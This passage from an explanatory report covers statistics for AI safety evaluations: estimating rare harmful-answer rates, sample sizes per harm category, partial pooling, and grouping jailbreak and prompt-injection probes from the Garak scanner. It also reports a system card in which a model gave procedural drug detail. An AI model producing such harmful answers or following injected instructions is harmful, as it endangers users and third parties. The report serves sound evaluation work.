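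More discriminating procedures therefore need fewer trials, but a high success rate alone does not make a procedure discriminating. Each trial is one whole attempt, however many prompts it contains. The evaluator can learn the first chance only by trying the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results of these tests.

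A second way to save trials is to replace the safe-or-unsafe verdict with a probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated for each request the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer. They converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

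ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. A sample of 1,000 requests shows roughly how risky the worst one in 1,000 is, and the extended line predicts how risky the worst one in 100,000 would be.

In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk of the worst request. Forecasts of the chance that any request would produce the harmful answer were less accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 20 when starting from 1,000 requests. The forecasts are precise enough to warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing will have some in wide use, but too rough to certify a limit on the risk. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and it depends heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest.

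The third approach is importance sampling. The evaluator draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. Angell and colleagues could estimate failure rates near 0.01% for a single request using 500 answers, and they generally needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as ordinary sampling requires.

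The same idea works for prompts when failures are concentrated in a few inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of a tenth of that takes about ten million ordinary samples. The paper studied variations on school mathematics problems and found that one model made 82% of its errors on one template when a particular fraction appeared in the question. Sampling such inputs more often cut the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. If harmful answers are as concentrated, a benchmark could easily miss the few requests that cause most of them.

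Importance sampling will usually give too low an estimate if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, and the error bar may not reveal the problem. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such samplers reproduce a small model's rare behaviours, using a billion labelled answers as the reference. No method was accurate while using little compute. The methods that used little compute stopped improving while their match to the reference was still poor, and the simplest form of training caught up with them only after about a million model runs.

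In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events without altering the model. They split a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each more severe than the last, and multiply the probabilities. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, and a tenth of those reach each of the next two, the final event has a probability of 0.1%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. A harm category would need a graded severity scale, because a safe-or-unsafe verdict lacks the natural intermediate levels that length has. The estimates also varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

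### One number for every category

A benchmark with the same number of prompts in every category can rule out the same failure rate in each. For common harms, such as those from legal advice, a few hundred prompts with no failures can show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of requests, which is enough for many purposes. With the same result for weapons, the model could still have a failure rate that a developer might find intolerable.

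At the rate OpenAI measured for sexual content, 110 per 100,000 messages, detecting a doubling takes about 21,000 messages from each model. At the rate it measured for self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000, detecting a doubling takes about 620,000.

Unequal quotas help up to a point. Suppose a team has 12,000 prompts for 12 categories. With 1,000 in each, a clean run rules out rates above 0.3% in every category. If ten of the categories only need a limit of 1%, 299 prompts are enough for each, and the other two can have about 4,500 each, which lowers their limit to 0.07%. Getting those two down to 0.001% would take about 300,000 prompts each. For a category like that, Kaur recommends that the developer state openly that clean results cannot certify it at any feasible sample size, and name the other evidence behind the decision to release.

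## NIST AI 800-3: one model for all categories instead of separate tests

Most of the calculations so far estimate each harm category's rate from its own prompts alone, then correct for the number of tests. A single statistical model can instead estimate the rates for all categories together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such an approach in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report's worked examples are tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the method also suits safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

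### Two kinds of accuracy

Keller and colleagues distinguish a language model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from the accuracy it would have on all questions like them (generalized accuracy). The choice between these two measures is also why GPT-5 had two standard errors on the medium-risk suicide questions.

The researchers ran 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares several ways of calculating intervals for accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts variation between questions as error even though the questions are fixed. The same formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times makes the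 estimate more precise, and a mixed model narrows the interval further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST leaves the choice of formula to the evaluator, who should start from the purpose of the test and the available data. For example, the claim that a model is weak on fraud is about generalized accuracy. The mixed model gives the narrowest intervals but requires the most assumptions, which NIST asks evaluators to state.

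### Difficulty and ability in one equation

The full name of the method is a generalized linear mixed model. "Generalized linear" means that the effects add up on a transformed scale, here the log-odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means that some effects are fixed quantities and others are random draws from a distribution. A simple version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b, with b ~ Normal(0, σ²)

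where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This resembles the item response formula used earlier for safety prompts. The random part is the distribution of difficulties, whose spread σ comes from the data. It also describes questions that nobody has written yet, which is what generalized accuracy requires.

The evaluator averages P over that distribution to get generalized accuracy. With θ = 2 and σ = 2, a language model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its accuracy across all questions is only 78%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

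The fitted model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Answers to the same table question were more consistent than answers to the same logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore favour new questions for the table task, while repeating questions would help more with the logic task.

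GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were estimated to be harder than its physics and biology questions. As with harm categories, this could mean that the questions are harder or that the language models know less chemistry. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates.

### Ten prompts and 200 prompts at the same rate

Harm categories can have a distribution too. The evaluator assumes that the true unsafe-response rates of all the categories scatter around an overall mean μ with a standard deviation s, and estimates both from the data. Each category's estimate is then a compromise between its own rate and the overall mean:

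estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × μ, with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of prompts in the category. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, then k = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1. Statisticians call this method partial pooling or shrinkage.

Suppose that the categories average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then k is 35, and the formula works as if every category had 35 extra prompts, 3.5 of them with unsafe answers. Take two categories that both have an observed rate of 30%:

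| Prompts | Unsafe answers | 95% interval, category alone | Pooled estimate | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% | 14% | 6% to 26% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% | 27% | 22% to 33% |

The 35 extra prompts outweigh the ten real ones in the smaller category but hardly affect the estimate for the category with 200. The smaller category's estimate moves most of the way to the mean, because three failures in ten could easily be due to chance.

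How far the estimates move also depends on how much the categories differ. An extreme rate in one category is more plausible when rates vary widely across categories, so with a standard deviation of 15 points, k falls to 3 and the two estimates become 25% and 30%.

### When pooling can replace a correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that this kind of model often removes the need for a separate correction for many tests. A correction such as Bonferroni leaves each estimate unchanged and widens the interval around it. Partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other, so fewer gaps look large. Gelman and his colleagues also worry less about false alarms than about errors in the direction or size of a gap.

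For two groups with the same sampling error, pooling divides the usual test statistic by

√(1 + (sampling variance / variance between groups))

The next table applies this to 100 prompts per category at an overall rate of 10%, where the standard error of each category's rate is 3 percentage points.

| Method | Smallest significant gap between two categories |
|---|---|
| Single test, no correction | 8 points |
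| Bonferroni, 10 pairs | 12 points |
| Bonferroni, 45 pairs | 14 points |
| Pooling, categories vary by 9 points | 9 points |
| Pooling, categories vary by 3 points | 12 points |
| Pooling, categories vary by 1 point | 26 points |

The pooling formula does not include the number of tests. This partly addresses Perneger's complaint, because adding 27 categories to a study changes the result for self-harm only by changing the estimated mean and spread.

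Gelman and colleagues tested pooling on data patterned after a study of exam coaching in eight schools. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew eight true effects that differed little from one another, generated noisy results and compared all 28 pairs. Without pooling or correction, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. The share of simulations with at least one significant pair fell from 47% to 5%. For average mathematics scores in US states, where the true differences are large, the pooled analysis found more differences than a false-discovery correction.

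The guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. Gelman (2016) argues in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* that the title's claim holds if the prior distribution and the model of the data are correct. Ogle et al. (2019) are more cautious. They write that hierarchical Bayesian work lacks a clear procedure for multiple comparisons, although they cite the pooling argument as a reason for less concern. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman himself calling it an irony that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". Pooling covers only the comparisons in the model, so it can't correct for an evaluator who tries several ways of grouping the prompts and fits the model to the most striking one.

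Some mixed models do not pool the effects being compared. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used a bias test and SafetyBench, gave each prompt its own random term because the same prompts recurred under several conditions. These terms accounted for the repeated prompts but did not shrink the differences between conditions, so it was sensible that the study still applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its main tests.

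### One dangerous category among safe ones

The main objection to pooling in safety work is that it can hide the category that matters most. For example, a test might have 12 categories of 20 prompts each, with one unsafe answer in each of eleven categories and six in the twelfth, weapons. The average rate is 7.1%, and the observed variation implies a spread of about 4.5 percentage points between the true rates. Pooling then lowers the estimate for weapons from 30% to 16%.

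Suppose the developer will not release a model whose true rate for weapons is above 20%. If every rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the 20 weapons prompts alone give an 89% probability that the true rate exceeds this limit. Pooling lowers this probability to about 21%. A full Bayesian analysis would also allow for uncertainty about the spread, so its figures would differ somewhat. With 200 prompts per category and the same observed rates, pooling has much less effect, and the pooled estimate for weapons is 29%, which is above the limit.

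The highest of 12 small samples usually exaggerates the true rate, so the pooled estimate of 16% is the better guess on average if the weapons category comes from the same distribution as the others. But a developer may have reason to expect otherwise, for instance because the safety training covered the other 11 harms more thoroughly. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), a paper on methods for inferring causes, warns that a hand-built catalogue of methods is not a random sample merely because it is large, and the same is true of a hand-built list of harms.

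A distribution with heavier tails limits the damage by allowing a few categories to lie far from the rest, so the model shrinks them less. The evaluator can also pool only categories that are plausibly similar. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats broad domains such as coding and law as independent and links only the subdomains within each. Similarly, a safety test could pool several kinds of fraud but estimate weapons separately. The evaluator can easily publish the raw count beside every pooled estimate, and six failures in 20 should prompt a retest regardless of the pooled estimate.

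### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has released software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) nests answers within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and estimates all the levels together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since one difficult task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

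The first HiBayES example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated scores were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores. Equal weights would likewise keep HarmBench's oversized copyright category from counting more than the others.

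The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same two domains. The third covers GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks that each model attempted about ten times. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. The statistical model predicted the data better when it gave each task its own probability of success, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach for agents. GPT-5's answers to the suicide questions showed a similar pattern.

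Safety evaluators should check two of the framework's choices before copying them. The first is the prior for the spread between domains, which in the first two examples favours values around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. At a failure rate of 10%, that is about one percentage point. If the spread were exactly 0.1, a category with three failures in ten would get a pooled estimate of 10.2%, almost the same as the overall mean. The first example had thousands of answers, enough to override this prior, but ten prompts would be too few. NIST AI 800-3 advises simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, which would show that this prior makes nearly identical categories likely.

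In HiBayES, two results count as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. A small sample can make two results look equivalent because its interval is wide. For example, a category with 3 failures in 10 has an interval from 11% to 60%, which contains the interval for 400 failures in 1,000 (37% to 43%). The two would count as equivalent, although the first category's true rate could be 15%. An equivalence test that fixes the largest acceptable difference in advance avoids this problem.

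Luettgau and colleagues state that no adjustment for multiple comparisons is needed, because one model estimates everything. Their examples have thousands of answers, so they do not show how reliable the claims would be with fewer than 20 answers.

### Finding the clusters automatically

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested a Bayesian model on small sets of prompts. The model pools similar prompts within one test rather than pooling harm categories. It infers which prompts belong together from their text, whereas clustered standard errors require someone to specify the groups.

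The method converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts with similar numbers. All prompts in a group share one success rate. The method tries many different numbers of groups and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. It then averages the groups' rates with equal weight, so twenty near-copies of one attack count no more than one unusual attack.

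The researchers used four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, and ran each prompt 25 times on two small models. They then predicted the results for prompts held out of the analysis. Grouping prompts reduced the average prediction error by 4% for instructions hidden in a translation task and by up to 73% for prompts that try to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

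The correction can change a comparison between models. On the control-code prompts, the plain success rates were 31% for one model and 21% for the other, but after grouping they were 26% and 24%.

Some of the improvement reflects the test's design. The researchers split the prompts so that each held-out set had a similar mix of groups to the rest, so the model was predicting new variants of attacks it had already seen. The intervals have a similar limit. In one analysis, the interval for the control-code prompts was 25% to 26% with grouping and 22% to 40% without it. The narrower interval reflects uncertainty about the groups in this test, but not about which other attacks a new test might contain, so in NIST's terms it is closer to benchmark accuracy than to generalized accuracy.

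### Planning the sample by simulation

No simple formula gives the sample size for a model like this, because each category's result depends on all the others. The evaluator can simulate the whole study instead, as Card and colleagues recommend for such designs:

1. Assume an overall failure rate, a spread between categories and a number of prompts for each category. If prompts share templates, also assume how strongly their verdicts correlate.
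2. Draw a true rate for every category, then give one category a rate that would be unacceptable.
3. Generate a safe or unsafe verdict for every prompt.
4. Fit the planned model and record whether it flags the dangerous category and whether it wrongly flags any other.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the successes. If the power is 80%, the count will be accurate to within about 2.5 points.
6. Change the number of prompts until the power is high enough.

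The definition of success in step 4 has to match the decision. Suppose that the categories average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as before, and that the dangerous one has a true rate of 30%. The evaluator flags a category when the probability that its rate exceeds 15% is at least 95%. If the mean and spread are already known, the chance of a flag can be calculated without simulation:

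| Prompts in the dangerous category | Chance of a flag, category alone | Chance of a flag, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 30% |
| 80 | 95% | 80% |

Pooling doubles the number of prompts needed to catch this category but produces fewer false alarms. With 40 prompts, a separate test would flag a category with a true rate of exactly 15% 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% with pooling. For a harm like weapons, many developers would prefer the extra false alarms to doubling the number of prompts.

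In a real study, the fit must also estimate the mean and spread, so the full simulation is still necessary. A dangerous category widens the estimated spread, which weakens the shrinkage and makes a flag more likely. Even with unlimited prompts, the fit can estimate the spread only to within about 21% from 12 categories and about 35% from five.

The spread replaces the effect size as the hardest number to guess. Released results from an earlier benchmark can suggest a value, but the evaluator should also run the simulation with a smaller and a larger value. If the plan works for only one of these values, it needs more prompts.

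### What a developer reports

The European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models. Anthropic lists the code among the rules that its compliance framework covers.

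Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time (± 0.73 points), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16) for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

Most of that 1.67-point drop came from requests about illegal substances. The discussion gives neither a rate nor a number of prompts for that area, but if all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, its rate must have fallen by more than 13 points. A reader who saw only the overall rate and its narrow interval would not suspect a change of that size in one category. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use while still giving procedural detail.

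The intervals are hard to interpret without sample sizes. If they are ordinary 95% intervals for independent answers, they imply about 3,600 answers from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. If they instead account for similarity between prompts, the real numbers are larger.

The card does give separate rates for child safety. In long conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (± 6 points) and Claude Mythos 5 did so 89% of the time (± 5). Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the change from Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1 runs from a 3-point improvement to a 13-point decline, so a substantial decline remains possible.

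The card gives the most detail on a new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake online personas, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the true rate were 85% and all 160 conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. If conversations from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 13 points, and adding more conversations per scenario would barely reduce it.

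Anthropic also warns against comparing scores between categories in these longer tests, because each risk area has its own grading rubric. The warning also applies to partial pooling, since shrinking the child-safety score towards the influence-operations score makes sense only if both measure failure in roughly the same way. There is little reason to assume this when the rubrics differ.
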